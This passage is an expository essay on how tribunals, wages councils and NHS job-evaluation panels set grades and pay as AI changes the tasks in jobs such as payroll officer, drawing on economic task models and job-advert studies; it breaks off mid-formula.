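# Setting Job Grades and Pay Centrally While AI Changes the Work

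## How central bodies decide what a job is worth

A central pay body is a tribunal, council, agency or joint committee that sets job grades or pay rates for many employers or workplaces at once. Its members define types or levels of job in writing, rank them, and set a pay rate for each. Each definition, with its pay rate, is called a classification, or informally a grade. More than a fifth of Australian employees earn the minimum rate for a grade that a tribunal wrote, and a joint committee of employers and unions maintains the grading rules for most staff of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Such systems are easiest to run when jobs change slowly, but AI can quickly change the tasks in a job without changing its title.

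A payroll officer for a few hundred people might enter hours and new starters, compare each month's totals with the last, chase discrepancies, and answer colleagues who think they have been underpaid. If her employer buys an AI system that does the data entry and routine checks, her job could be seen as bigger, because she is now responsible for the system's output, or smaller, because the system does much of what she trained to do. A single firm could settle the question in a conversation, but a central pay body has to settle it for everyone in the same classification, including payroll officers whose employers have bought no such system, and by a procedure that both employers and unions will accept.

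### Tribunals, councils and panels

Many private-sector payroll officers in Australia are covered by an award, a legally binding text in which an independent tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, sets minimum pay and conditions by classification. Employers and unions present evidence to the Commission. Its *Clerks—Private Sector Award 2020* (2020) binds private-sector employers across the country, and their staff, where the work is wholly or mainly clerical and no other award with clerical grades applies. Under this award, clerks record payroll data at Level 2, calculate and maintain wage records at Level 3, complete payroll data for authorisation at Level 4, and administer an organisation's payroll at Level 5. The employer chooses the level and must tell the employee in writing. From July 2025 the minimum was $28.12 an hour in the first year of Level 2 and $32.45 at Level 5. The Level 5 minimum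 was therefore about 115 per cent of the first-year Level 2 minimum, a percentage known as a relativity.

Each year an Expert Panel of the Fair Work Commission reviews the rates in all awards, after receiving submissions from the Australian Government (2026) and others. The *Annual Wage Review 2026* (2026) raised them by 4.75 per cent from July and counted almost 2.8 million people, 21.1 per cent of all employees, on an award minimum. A uniform rise does not change how rates compare with one another. To change the rate for one kind of work relative to others, a union can bring a work value case, or the Commission can start one itself. According to the Australian Nursing and Midwifery Federation's guide *What Are Work Value Cases*, the law allows three grounds for a new rate: the nature of the work, the skill or responsibility it involves, and the conditions in which people do it. If the case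 succeeds, the Commission amends the award by determination, and the new rates become enforceable minimums.

Until 1993, wages councils set minimum pay in many low-paid British industries. Each was a statutory body covering one industry. Before 1945 these bodies were called trade boards. A minister could create one where an industry had no adequate way of settling pay. Under the *Employment Protection Act 1975*, the minister appointed up to three independent members, one of them as chairman, while employers' associations and trade unions chose the rest, for terms of up to five years. Under the *Wages Councils Act 1979*, a council set pay by order, after publishing its proposals and allowing at least fourteen days for written objections. If a contract promised less than the statutory minimum, the minimum applied instead, and an employer who underpaid risked a fine of up to £100 for each offence.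 Councils could set different rates for different cases, and so for different grades, but the section that gave them this power did not say what makes one job worth more than another.

Job evaluation is a procedure for ranking jobs by their demands, whoever holds them and whatever the market pays. The NHS has used one scheme since 2004 for everybody on its main national contract, Agenda for Change. The rules are in the NHS Staff Council's *NHS Job evaluation handbook* (2024), which employers and unions agreed jointly. At each NHS employer a panel applies them, preferably with two trained members from management and two from the union side. The members must reach consensus, and nobody has a casting vote. They produce a scored report that places the job in a pay band. Under NHS Employers' *New annex 31 of the NHS TCS Handbook* (2026), in force since April 2026, the scheme is as contractually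 binding on employers as any other term of employment.

### From a description to a pay rate

The NHS scheme uses the point-factor method. Evaluators score a job on weighted factors such as knowledge and responsibility, add the points, and convert the total to a grade.

Central bodies begin by describing the job. In a full evaluation, the jobholder completes a long questionnaire, two trained analysts (one from each side) interview the jobholder about the answers, and the jobholder, the line manager and both analysts sign the result. The description covers the duties the jobholder actually carries out, usually going by the past year, and leaves out what colleagues do or what the jobholder might do in other circumstances.

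A panel then uses the signed questionnaire to assess the job on 16 factors. Each factor has between four and eight levels with written definitions, and the panel picks the level that best fits the evidence. Each level carries a fixed number of points, up to a total of 1,000 across all factors, so the scoring chart already sets the weights. Knowledge can earn up to 240 points, each of the six responsibility factors up to 60, and physical effort, mental effort, emotional effort and working conditions up to 25 each. Points also rise faster at higher levels, so moving from the first to the second level of knowledge adds 20 points, while moving from the seventh to the eighth adds 44.

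The scheme's designers gave knowledge the most weight because they regarded the NHS as a knowledge-based organisation. They found that the ranking of jobs hardly changed under several other weightings, and that only extreme weights would have changed it much. The choice of scheme mattered more. In the 1990s an NHS working party evaluated one agreed list of jobs with six commercial schemes and got significantly different rank orders. Schemes are built quite differently; the consultancy Hay Group, for example, scores jobs on three main factors, while the NHS uses 16. Two careful schemes may therefore rank the same job, such as payroll officer, differently even before AI changes the work.

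The panel then adds the points and reads the band off a table, where 216 to 270 points is Band 3 and 271 to 325 is Band 4. A separate scale sets the pay for each band. In England from April 2026, according to NHS Employers' *NHS Terms and Conditions 2026 (Agenda for Change)* (2026), Band 3 starts at £25,760 and reaches £27,476 after two years, while Band 4 starts at £28,392 and reaches £31,157 after three.

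Few jobs go through all of this individually. National evaluators have already scored common jobs and published the results as profiles. These serve as benchmark jobs, whose value the parties agree first and against which panels place the others. A local panel compares its job with a profile factor by factor. It may accept differences of one level on up to five factors, provided that none concerns knowledge or freedom to act and that the total score stays inside the band. If AI moves the knowledge a job requires outside the profile's range, even by one level, the match fails, and the panel must find another profile or send the job for full evaluation.

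*National profiles for Finance* (NHS Employers, 2023) places the Finance Officer, the closest NHS job to the payroll officer's, in Band 3, with a total of 223 to 270 points. Fast, accurate keyboard input earns 27 points for physical skill, while standard keyboard skill earns 15. If software took over the input and nothing else changed, a job at the bottom of the profile would lose 12 points, drop to 211 and fall into Band 2, which pays a flat £25,272. A job at the top of the profile is one point short of Band 4, so slightly more responsibility elsewhere would lift it into that band if it kept its keyboard points. The same software could therefore cause one officer's job to be regraded (moved to another grade because its content has changed) while another's stays in Band 3.

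### One job, two readings

A simpler, invented scheme with four factors illustrates the difficulty. Before AI, the payroll officer's job scores 250, in a band of 240 to 299. An AI system then takes over data entry and routine checks, and two panels re-evaluate the job.

| Factor | Before AI | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 120 | 120 | 90 |
| Responsibility | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Effort | 40 | 30 | 30 |
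| Conditions | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 250 | 260 | 210 |
| Outcome | Band 240–299 | Same band | One band lower |

Both panels accept that the work now takes less effort. Panel A reasons that the officer still needs all her old knowledge to catch the software's mistakes, because they will look plausible, and that she now signs off work she did not do herself. Panel B reasons that the software applies the pay rules for her, so a person with less training could handle what remains. It also reasons that her responsibility is no heavier than before, because she was always accountable for a correct payroll.

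Both panels followed the rules. They used the same factors, weights and band boundaries, and nothing in the scheme shows which is right. If a panel took A's view of responsibility and B's view of knowledge, the total would be 230, still a band lower. So the officer's pay depends mostly on whether her job still requires the knowledge it used to.

Some of that is a matter of fact that investigators could check, such as how often the software errs, who catches the errors, and whether a less experienced colleague copes when the officer is on leave. But the facts may differ between employers. If one asks its officer to audit every pay run and another asks its officer to press a button and forward complaints, both panels are right, each about a different workplace. This is a bigger problem for an award or a council order, which covers a whole industry or occupation, than for a local panel looking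 at one post.

The rest of the disagreement is about rules, and existing rules only partly settle it. The NHS Staff Council tells panels to score the knowledge a job actually requires, whatever qualification the paperwork lists. Panel B could cite that if the officer hardly ever intervenes. Panel A could reply that every pay run requires someone who can recognise a rare error, even if that run contains none. More careful scoring will not make the two panels agree until somebody decides how much to count knowledge that is needed but rarely used.

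### Where the delay comes from

Lag is the time between a change in what a job involves and the matching change in its classification or pay. Delays can build up at several points, and the first is noticing that the job has changed. Under the clerks' award, an employer introducing new technology must notify and consult staff only after making a definite decision to carry out a major change that is likely to have significant effects. The duty would probably not apply when a payroll officer starts using an AI assistant for a task or two, and consultation does not itself reopen her grade. In the NHS, managers should review each job description at least every three years, and ideally every year.

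When the work in an NHS job changes, its description has to change too. The jobholder and manager must agree on the new text, and NHS Employers asks only that they do so within a reasonable time. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes through the local grievance procedure. Trained evaluators, not the manager, judge whether the changes are significant enough to re-evaluate the job. For a newly created post, the handbook recommends waiting between a few months and a full year so that the work can settle before a panel grades it again. This is sensible if the job does settle, but when software changes every few months, a panel might wait a year and then grade an arrangement that the employer is about to replace.

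Hearing the parties takes longest when a decision has the widest effects. In a 2025 decision on several awards, the Fair Work Commission considered the history of the pharmacists' award, the available data, the parties' positions and evidence, whether pharmacists' work was undervalued, the cost to employers and the date of effect. According to the ANMF, most work value cases take several years, and longer when the parties dispute the evidence. The parties know the work best but also stand to gain or lose from the result, which creates a risk of capture, where groups steer a public decision that governs their own interests.

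The decision itself can take little time by comparison. An NHS panel has 12 weeks from when everyone has agreed the job documents. The 12 weeks restart if the panel cannot match the job and sends it for full evaluation. A dissatisfied jobholder then has three months to ask for a review, which adds another 12 weeks. Because three years may also pass between reviews of the job description, a post could be in the wrong band for almost four years without anyone missing a deadline. Time spent agreeing the documents would add to that.

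The pay increase comes last, and central bodies often phase it in to protect employers' budgets. In its 2026 review, the Fair Work Commission planned to introduce increases for dental assistants, pharmacists and other mostly female occupations over the next few years. Backdating can make up some of the pay that workers lose through delay. An NHS employer must normally backdate a new band to the day the jobholder and manager agreed that the job had changed, which may be later than the change itself. A wages council could not backdate an increase to before the day its members agreed the new terms.

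Some of this delay is useful, because the records that slow a panel down also protect its decision. In 2008 an employment judge upheld the striking-out of one health trust's defence against equal pay claims because the trust had not disclosed its grading documents. Wages councils had to allow fourteen days for objections, which suggests that consultation can be quick when nobody has to prove what the work is worth.

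### When a grade is still meaningful

A grade must pass three tests to survive a change in the work. Its description must match what people in the grade do. Its place in the ranking must follow from the body's stated criteria, so that another competent panel with the same facts would rank it the same way. Its pay rate must still determine what people in the job earn and attract enough people to it.

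The clerks' award in force in January 2026 still listed typewriters, dictaphones and shorthand among the typical skills of Level 2. The outdated list does little harm because the Commission tells employers to classify clerks mainly by the level's general characteristics, such as how much supervision and judgement the work involves, and to treat the listed duties only as a guide. These general characteristics can still apply when the machines change, but they give an employer little help in deciding whether a payroll officer who supervises software belongs at Level 3 or Level 4.

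A panel can apply every ranking criterion faithfully and still grade a job that nobody does any more, if the description is out of date. Even when jobs are described and ranked correctly, the official rate may not be what people are paid. Australia's National Minimum Wage is a lawful order, but only a negligible fraction of the workforce receives it because awards and agreements cover nearly everyone else. A rate that does determine pay can still fail to attract staff. Before 2004, more than 20 joint committees and subcommittees graded NHS staff. According to the NHS Staff Council, this system could not respond quickly to new technology even when everyone wanted it to, and its slowness to follow the outside labour market caused severe shortages in some areas. The committees added increments for hard-to-fill posts, but this did not solve the problem. Such additions also weaken the ranking,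 because two jobs with equal points will no longer earn equal pay if, for example, employers must pay a premium to get payroll officers who can supervise AI.

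## What economic theory says a change of tasks does to a job's value

The two panels that re-evaluated the payroll officer's job disagreed about how much knowledge it still required. Economists who study automation ask what employers will pay for a job once machines have taken over some of its tasks. Knowledge raises pay in a labour market when few people have it, whereas it counts in an evaluation scheme because the scheme's designers chose to give it points.

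### The task model

Most of this research uses a task model, in which a firm needs a list of tasks done and gives each one to workers or machines, whichever costs less. Every task has to be done. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car assembly line, where welding the chassis does not make up for missing brakes. When software improves or gets cheaper, the firm moves tasks from workers to machines, and demand for the workers falls. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, so the firm may sell more of it and need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks also add to demand for workers. Pay can rise or fall, and workers do worst when the machine is barely better than the person it replaces, because the firm then gains little to spend on extra hiring.

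In this basic form, the model counts tasks but does not account for how hard they are, so two jobs that lose the same share of their tasks to software should fare about equally. Many forecasters similarly expect demand to fall for jobs with high AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up. A central pay body that followed this reasoning would mark down every job in proportion to the work AI had taken over.

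### Why bookkeepers gained and inventory clerks lost

Two American occupations show what is wrong with counting. Bookkeepers and accounting clerks used to spend much of their time recording transactions and reconciling bank statements. Inventory clerks compiled inventories, computed prices and checked stock against specifications. Computers could do most of this, so both jobs were highly exposed. The economists Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared what happened to them between 1980 and 2018, with pay adjusted for inflation:

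| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Between 1980 and 2018, bookkeepers' pay rose by 39 per cent while almost a third of their jobs disappeared, and inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 per cent while their numbers nearly tripled. An inventory clerk's pay went from 109 per cent of a bookkeeper's to 68 per cent. If a tribunal had fixed the 1980 pay ratio, inventory clerks would still have earned more than bookkeepers in 2018, the reverse of the market's ranking.

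Autor and Thompson explain the difference by the tasks that computers left to people. Software took over recording transactions, but bookkeepers still had to solve problems and make decisions that take training. Inventory clerks no longer had to compute prices, and their remaining work was counting, stocking and weighing things, which nearly anyone can do.

Their model adds two assumptions to the task model. First, expertise, the scarce knowledge a task requires, comes in levels, and a worker can do every task up to her own level and none above it. Second, employers cannot split up the tasks in a job, so each worker must be able to do all the tasks in it that machines do not. For instance, professionals file their own travel claims because only the traveller knows why she spent the money.

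Under these assumptions, a worker can take a job if *e* ≥ *h* or *m* ≥ *h*, where *h* is the level of the hardest task in the job, *e* is the worker's expertise and *m* is the highest level of task that machines can do. Every job also contains some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that any adult can do but machines cannot.

Suppose a job's hardest task requires skill level 6, and machines improve from level 2 to level 5. Machines now do most of the job's skilled tasks, but the rest still require people at level 6 or above, so no new people qualify. Those who already qualify produce more, and their pay rises. When machines reach level 6, only tasks that anyone can do remain. Many people enter the job, and pay drops at once to match other jobs that need no training. Pay can therefore rise for years as automation advances and then fall suddenly. A pay body that judged by recent trends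 would still be raising the rate when market pay fell.

The prediction about employment is less clear. In the formal model, the number of people in a job stays the same when software takes over its easier tasks, so the job shrinks only relative to others that have opened up. Autor and Thompson go further in their data analysis, where they treat a rise in the average difficulty of a job's tasks as if it reduced the number of people who qualify. They acknowledge that bookkeeping may also have shrunk because businesses need only so much of it, however cheap it gets.

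### What four decades of job descriptions show

To test the idea on the whole labour market, Autor and Thompson identified the tasks that 303 occupations had lost and gained between two official American catalogues, the 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and the 2018 release of its online successor, O\*NET. They used a language model to convert each task description into numbers that represent its meaning, and counted a task as retained if the other year's list contained one close enough in meaning.

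Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the rarity of the words in each task description, because a task described in words that few people use probably needs a specialist. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". The method works without anyone judging the jobs, but it has limits. Executives score low because their tasks are described in vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Miners score below farmers yet earn more, and for this they quote Adam Smith's explanation that dirty and dangerous work has to pay better.

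File clerks illustrate the calculation. By 2018 they no longer keyed data onto punched cards, and losing this and other tasks raised the job's average expertise by 0.23 of a standard deviation (the typical spread between occupations). They had also started typing data into computers, and gaining tasks of this kind lowered the average by 0.28. The net effect was a fall of only 0.05.

Autor and Thompson then estimated this equation, with every change expressed per decade:

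change in log hourly pay = *a* + *b* × (change in expertise) + *c* × (net change in the number of tasks) + *g* + error

Here *a* is a constant and *g* allows for pay trends in each of 12 broad groups of occupations. They estimated *b* at 0.175, with a standard error of 0.047, and *c* at 0.334, with a standard error of 0.123. If the number of tasks stays the same, a rise in expertise of one standard deviation predicts about 18 per cent higher pay. One standard deviation is a very large change, most of the distance in expertise between a proofreader's job and an electrician's. A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation over a decade predicts a gain of less than 2 per cent. By comparison, starting pay in England is about 10 per cent higher in NHS Band 4 than in Band 3.

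The same 10 per cent rise predicts about 5 per cent fewer jobs, while a 10 per cent increase in the number of tasks predicts 14 per cent more. So extra tasks raise both pay and employment, while harder tasks raise pay but reduce employment. The employment result comes almost entirely from tasks that jobs lost. The estimate for added tasks is too imprecise to mean much.

These are correlations, and something else might have changed both the tasks and the pay. Autor and Thompson therefore relied on the fact that computers mostly replace routine work. Routine tasks made up half of all listed tasks in 1977 and less than a third in 2018. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would have changed if all its 1977 routine tasks had vanished, a figure that later events could not influence. Pay rose faster where this calculation predicted a gain in expertise and more slowly where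 it predicted a loss. Employment changed as predicted only after they excluded four occupations that had nearly collapsed, including telephone operators and textile machine operators. The evidence on pay is therefore stronger than the evidence on jobs, and the theory explains little about occupations that machines replace altogether.

Changes in expertise explain only about 4 per cent of the differences in pay growth that remain after allowing for the other factors in the equation. Autor and Thompson also could not tell precisely how much of the rise in pay came from employers paying the same people more and how much from their hiring different people. A pay body that sets the rate for a job regardless of who holds it would want to count only the higher pay for the same people.

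### Tasks that become common elsewhere

Pay may also depend on how many other occupations do the same tasks. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon, 2026) uses the same two catalogues to count the other occupations that perform each task, and defines an occupation as more unique if fewer others share its tasks. The catalogues yielded 134,897 task statements, 114,873 from 1977 and 20,024 from 2018, or 98,937 after merging those with the same wording. (The abstract gives a total of 196,563, which matches neither total.)

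Occupations that became less unique between 1977 and 2018 had slower pay growth. Within broad occupational groups, and after adjusting for changes in workers' age, education, sex and race, pay grew about 45 per cent more for each standard deviation of extra uniqueness. The link is much weaker without that adjustment (estimate 0.257, standard error 0.152), and it disappears if the groups are also left out. Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon do not claim that the link is causal. They suggest that workers whose tasks are common elsewhere are easier to replace and so have less bargaining power.

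Their results also cast doubt on simply counting tasks. When they counted the tasks each occupation had gained and lost, much as Autor and Thompson had done, they found almost no connection with pay. The two teams used the same catalogues but matched old tasks to new ones differently. If the matching method can make an effect appear or disappear, a tribunal should be wary of any single figure for how much a job has changed.

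### AI that makes hard tasks easier

An AI assistant may make a task easier for workers, so that a junior clerk can draft a letter about a complicated overpayment that once needed a senior clerk. In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this simplification. They distinguish it from automation, which takes tasks away from people, as bookkeeping software did, and from augmentation, which makes workers of every skill level faster at a task.

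Their model of the labour market draws on a survey that has followed Americans who were young in 1979. Workers in the model differ in five kinds of skill and can do tasks that are too hard for them, but less well. A worker one point short of a requirement, on a scale from 1 to 7, produces 4.3 per cent less at that task. As the requirements fall, less skilled workers move into skilled jobs gradually, so there is no sudden collapse of the kind Autor and Thompson describe.

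Althoff and Reichardt used language models to rate what AI could do to each task, then ran their economic model for slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate case, average pay rises by 28 per cent, and the ratio of high pay (the 90th percentile) to low pay (the 10th) falls by 24 per cent. Simplification accounts for this narrowing, and without it inequality would rise slightly. Employment grows most in architecture, engineering and science, where average pay also does worst, because more people can now do the work. Total wages fall most in office and administrative jobs, such as the payroll officer's.

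The size of these effects depends heavily on assumptions. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost to firms of adopting AI, the average pay gain shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent, though the pay ratio still falls by 15 per cent. They also assume that employers compete fully for workers and that nobody is unemployed. If the direction is right, a pay body that kept the pay ratios between grades fixed would preserve a gap that the market was closing.

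In the model, people learn by doing tasks slightly beyond their ability, so when tasks are simplified, they learn less and average skill falls. The payroll officer can recognise a rare error because she spent years processing payrolls by hand. If her successors never do that, the knowledge a grading panel wants to reward may become scarce, and employers may have to pay more for it later, after a period in which it seemed unnecessary.

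### When points and pay move apart

A point-factor scheme adds up a job's demands, so a gain on one factor can offset a loss on another. In Autor and Thompson's model, who can enter a job depends only on its hardest remaining task, so changes in the easier tasks can't offset a change in that one. One AI system can therefore move a job's points and its market pay in opposite directions.

If the software takes over only fast keyboard input, the payroll officer's job could drop from Band 3 to Band 2 under the NHS scheme. In the market, the same change should raise her pay, because typing was the part of the job that most people could do. She now spends the day on discrepancies and pay rules, so she gets through more of the work that fewer people can do.

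Now suppose the software applies the pay rules, and her employer uses the time saved to put her in charge of two more subsidiaries' payrolls. In the invented four-factor scheme, a panel might reasonably cut knowledge from 120 to 90, raise responsibility from 80 to 130 and lower effort from 40 to 30. With conditions unchanged at 10, the total rises from 250 to 260. But if people with much less training can now do the work, more of them will apply, and market pay will fall. Her score and market pay could also diverge if her main new duty were checking AI output. A panel would count that as an extra responsibility, but employers could hire people who had learned to do it in any other office job.

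None of this makes the panel wrong, because points measure only a job's demands, while market pay also depends on how many other people could meet them. Points and market pay usually go together because few people tend to be able to do demanding work. AI can make them diverge by changing the number of people who qualify faster than it changes the job's demands.

### Hayek's objection

Friedrich Hayek gave a general reason to trust the market figure. In his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, he argued that no central authority can gather the facts it would need to direct an economy, because this "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place" is scattered among many people. Prices let people respond to facts they do not know. If tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and its users economise, without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has discovered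 a new use for it.

In payroll, the scattered facts would include which software fails on backdated pay, which officer catches the failures, and whether anyone in town could replace her. If several firms compete for people who can audit an automated payroll, pay for those people rises, and other firms respond without studying the cause. A tribunal would have to collect the facts, average them across workplaces that differ, and write the result into a classification. Hayek also argued that economic problems arise only because circumstances change, since a static world would need only one plan. On this view, faster change should make central grading worse.

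Hayek was attacking the planning of whole economies, and bodies that grade jobs attempt much less. Such bodies also collect local knowledge, through questionnaires completed by NHS jobholders and evidence from Australian employers and unions. That answers part of his objection, but not the part about speed. Australian award rates are also minimums, so an employer who knows that good payroll officers have become scarce may pay them more, and the rate is a problem only when it is too high.

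### Is the market rate a fair measure?

A more basic reply is that market pay is not a neutral measure of a job's worth. Employers often have power over pay because workers cannot easily move. If a town has only three employers with payroll departments, each can pay its payroll officer less than her work brings in without losing her, and her pay may not rise when AI makes her more productive. The task models cannot show how common this is because, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, the basic versions assume perfectly competitive labour markets. If Vestrelli and Fronzetti Colladon are right that workers with common tasks have less bargaining power, some falls in pay reflect that weaker bargaining power rather than less valuable work.

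Market pay may also carry past discrimination forward. In Autor and Thompson's data, averaged over 1980 and 2018, dental assistants score higher on expertise than electricians or computer scientists, yet earned about $13 an hour when electricians earned about $21.50. The expertise measure may explain part of this mismatch, since dental vocabulary is rare whether or not the work is hard. But dental assistants are mostly women, and the Fair Work Commission has planned increases for several occupations, including theirs, on the ground that employers had long undervalued the work. A pay body that copied market rates would build any such undervaluation into its scale. Discrimination can also interact with changing tasks. According to research that Althoff and Reichardt cite, the pay gap between Black and white Americans stopped closing after 1980 because pay for abstract work rose while discrimination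 persisted.

Workers have market power too. Where the law requires a licence, AI may make the work much easier without opening the job to people who lack one, so pay can stay high for reasons unrelated to the work's difficulty.

Hayek's defenders can accept much of this and still say that employers learn something useful from prices. A shortage of payroll officers exists whether or not their pay is fair, and a panel that ignores it will not fill the vacancies. They can also argue that a firm which underpays good staff should lose them to rivals. But this only happens if workers can move, and rivals can take years to bid up pay that custom has held down.

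If Hayek's argument holds, central rates will soon be wrong when tasks change quickly. They will be too low for jobs in which AI has removed the easy work, and those jobs will go unfilled unless employers can pay a premium. They will be too high where AI has removed the difficult work, and employers will hire fewer newcomers than the technology would allow. If instead employers have a lot of power over pay, they will keep most of the gain when a job becomes more skilled and cut pay quickly when it becomes less skilled. A central minimum could then hold pay up without reducing employment, and might even attract more people into the work. Vacancies and employment should differ between the two cases after a pay-setting body leaves a rate unchanged while the tasks change.

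Both predictions depend on the pace of change. The pay gap between bookkeepers and inventory clerks shifted by a little over 1 per cent a year, so a grade four years out of date, roughly the delay that NHS deadlines permit, would have been wrong by about 5 per cent. If AI compressed the same shift into five years, most of it would happen within a four-year delay. Market pay would also lag, because employers rarely cut the wages of people already in post and displaced workers take time to find other jobs. The economists' models mostly compare the labour market before a change with the market after everyone has adjusted, so they are little help in predicting whether grades or market pay would catch up first.

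## How fast job content changes and how fast official job lists follow

Whether grades or market pay would catch up first depends partly on how quickly the work inside a job changes. Hardly anyone records this continuously, so economists mostly infer it from job adverts. Employers write adverts every day, while governments revise their official lists of occupations every few years at best. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how far a written description can fall behind the work.

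### Half a century of newspaper adverts

*The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) traces how the wording of 7.8 million job adverts in the Boston Globe, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal changed between 1950 and 2000. It counts words that signal five kinds of task, such as "bookkeeping" and "calculating" for routine cognitive work, "operating" for routine manual work, and "planning" for non-routine analytic work. Routine cognitive words fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per 1,000 words of advertising, routine manual words almost disappeared, and non-routine analytic words rose from 2.9 to 5.5.

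Most of the change in these totals came from changes within job titles, not from the economy having fewer clerks and more engineers. Atalay and colleagues first kept the 1950 mix of jobs and changed only the wording of the adverts for each job title, then let the mix change too. Changes under the same job title accounted for 88 per cent of the total, or 96 per cent with a narrower list of words. The share stayed above four-fifths when they estimated the tasks of everyone in work as well as new recruits. A pay scale tied to job titles would therefore have missed most of the change.

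The pace was uneven. Routine cognitive words fell by more than a third in the 1950s, which was about two-thirds of their total decline, and hardly changed after 1980. Nearly half of the rise in analytic words came in the 1990s. Individual jobs could also change suddenly. Adverts for machinists almost never mentioned computer-controlled machine tools before 1980, but by the 1990s they did so 1.7 times per 1,000 words. Over the same two decades, routine manual words in those adverts fell from 5.5 to 3.4 per 1,000. A body that reviewed machinists' grades every ten years could have found little to change in 1980 and a substantially different job in 1990.

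Among the 200 most common job titles, payroll clerk had the highest rate of routine cognitive words, at 15.9 per 1,000. Computers have long taken over work like payroll first.

Job adverts, however, are an imperfect record of the work people do. Firms may make a job sound better than it is to attract applicants, and they advertise only the posts they want to fill. Atalay and colleagues point out that exaggeration would distort the trend only if it had changed over time. That may have happened if "planning" and "coordinating" became fashionable words for work that people were already doing. The newspapers they studied also carried relatively few adverts for construction and factory work.

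### Chinese adverts since 2022

Evidence from the generative AI years points the other way. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, analysed 752.6 million adverts that employers placed on five Chinese recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. They used a language model to pick out task phrases from a sample, grouped phrases with the same meaning into 44,479 tasks, and searched every advert for them. From late 2023, advertised work shifted from tasks that language models could do towards hands-on, on-site work. This happened mainly because employers advertised fewer jobs in the exposed occupations. The mix of tasks within the occupations they kept advertising stayed about the same.

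Both findings may be right, since one covers fifty years and the other four and a half. An employer can stop recruiting in a week, but reorganising the work takes much longer. Adverts may not show recent changes because employers reuse them, and the 752.6 million postings contained only 116 million different texts. Chen, Fang and colleagues add that a weak economy could explain the pattern as well as AI could.

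If AI changes the tasks within jobs, a central pay body has to keep rewriting its job descriptions. If employers mostly stop hiring for jobs exposed to AI, the descriptions stay accurate for the people who remain, and the body has to decide whether the pay rate still makes sense for a shrinking occupation.

Employers also began asking for more qualifications from late 2023, but the work may not have become harder. Research that Chen, Fang and colleagues cite shows that the same firms demand more for the same job title when applicants are plentiful. A grading panel that treated a tougher advert as proof of a more demanding job could therefore raise the grade only because more people were looking for work.

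### Jobs that share a title

*Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025) looked at how AI might affect the UK Civil Service. The researchers collected 193,497 vacancies advertised between January 2019 and December 2024. They used a language model to extract 1,542,411 tasks from the adverts and score each one's exposure to AI from 0 to 1. Nobody had recorded how long staff spent on each task, so the researchers assumed that employers list the most time-consuming tasks first, and gave each task three-quarters of the weight of the one before it. A visa-processing job with six tasks scored 0.64 with this weighting, compared with 0.53 if all tasks had equal weight.

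They then grouped the jobs by the average and the spread of their task scores. About 21 per cent of jobs had low exposure, 62 per cent were in two middle groups, and 18 per cent were highly exposed. The size of the top group depends heavily on the definition. When they counted only jobs with at least 80 per cent of working time on highly exposed tasks, and adjusted the sample to match the whole workforce, 6.7 per cent of staff were highly exposed.

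Jobs that looked identical on paper varied widely. O\*NET has one entry for economists, and the model gave its tasks an average score of 0.65. The International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which the International Labour Organization maintains, also has one entry, but it lists different tasks, which averaged 0.74. Researchers often treat a job as automatable once it reaches 0.70, so economists would count as automatable under ISCO but not under O\*NET. The Civil Service, by contrast, advertised 2,773 posts for economists, containing 20,986 different tasks.

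The Chinese adverts show similar differences between employers, which are larger in some occupations than in others. Bookkeeping accounted for 68 per cent of the tasks mentioned for accountants in the lowest pay band and 49 per cent in the highest, where compliance and data analysis made up more of the job. For production workers, average exposure to language models was about 0.17 in the lowest pay band and 0.48 in the highest, because the better-paid jobs involved quality paperwork and coordination. Java developers had nearly the same tasks at every level of experience.

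A pay body could write one description for Java developers and expect it to fit most of them. With economists or production workers, it would face the payroll officer's problem on a larger scale. If AI takes over data preparation, which fills most of the week for some economists and almost none of it for others, a single grade will be wrong for one group or the other. A tribunal could split the grade, but it would need a dividing line that thousands of employers can apply and that will still make sense after the next improvement in the software. The NHS grades individual posts, so its panels will have to carry out more full evaluations as jobs diverge.

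Exposure scores show where AI could change jobs, not whether it has. Two economists with very different scores may do equally demanding work today and earn the same points. Their jobs will diverge only if their employers adopt AI and reorganise the work around it. The scores also come from a model released in October 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. Ledingham and colleagues suspect that the scores also understate AI's potential because job adverts tend to leave out the dull administrative tasks that AI could most easily do.

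If the scores are roughly right, the pressure to regrade will come mostly from the lower grades. Nearly half of senior civil service posts had low exposure, compared with 9 per cent of posts for executive officers, a junior grade with some decision-making. The researchers also asked the model what staff might do with the time saved. When it could invent new tasks, risk management, including checks on AI output, grew from 9 per cent of working time to more than 21 per cent. They think this is too high because a central team would probably do much of the checking for everyone. Still, Panel A credited the payroll officer with the same new duty, and panels that assessed posts one at a time could award extra points for it in every post.

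### What people actually use AI for

Records of AI use come closer to showing change than exposure scores do. Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, analysed 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are broader than tasks and recur across occupations. For each occupation the researchers then calculated:

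applicability = sum of (*c* × *s* × *w*) over the occupation's activities

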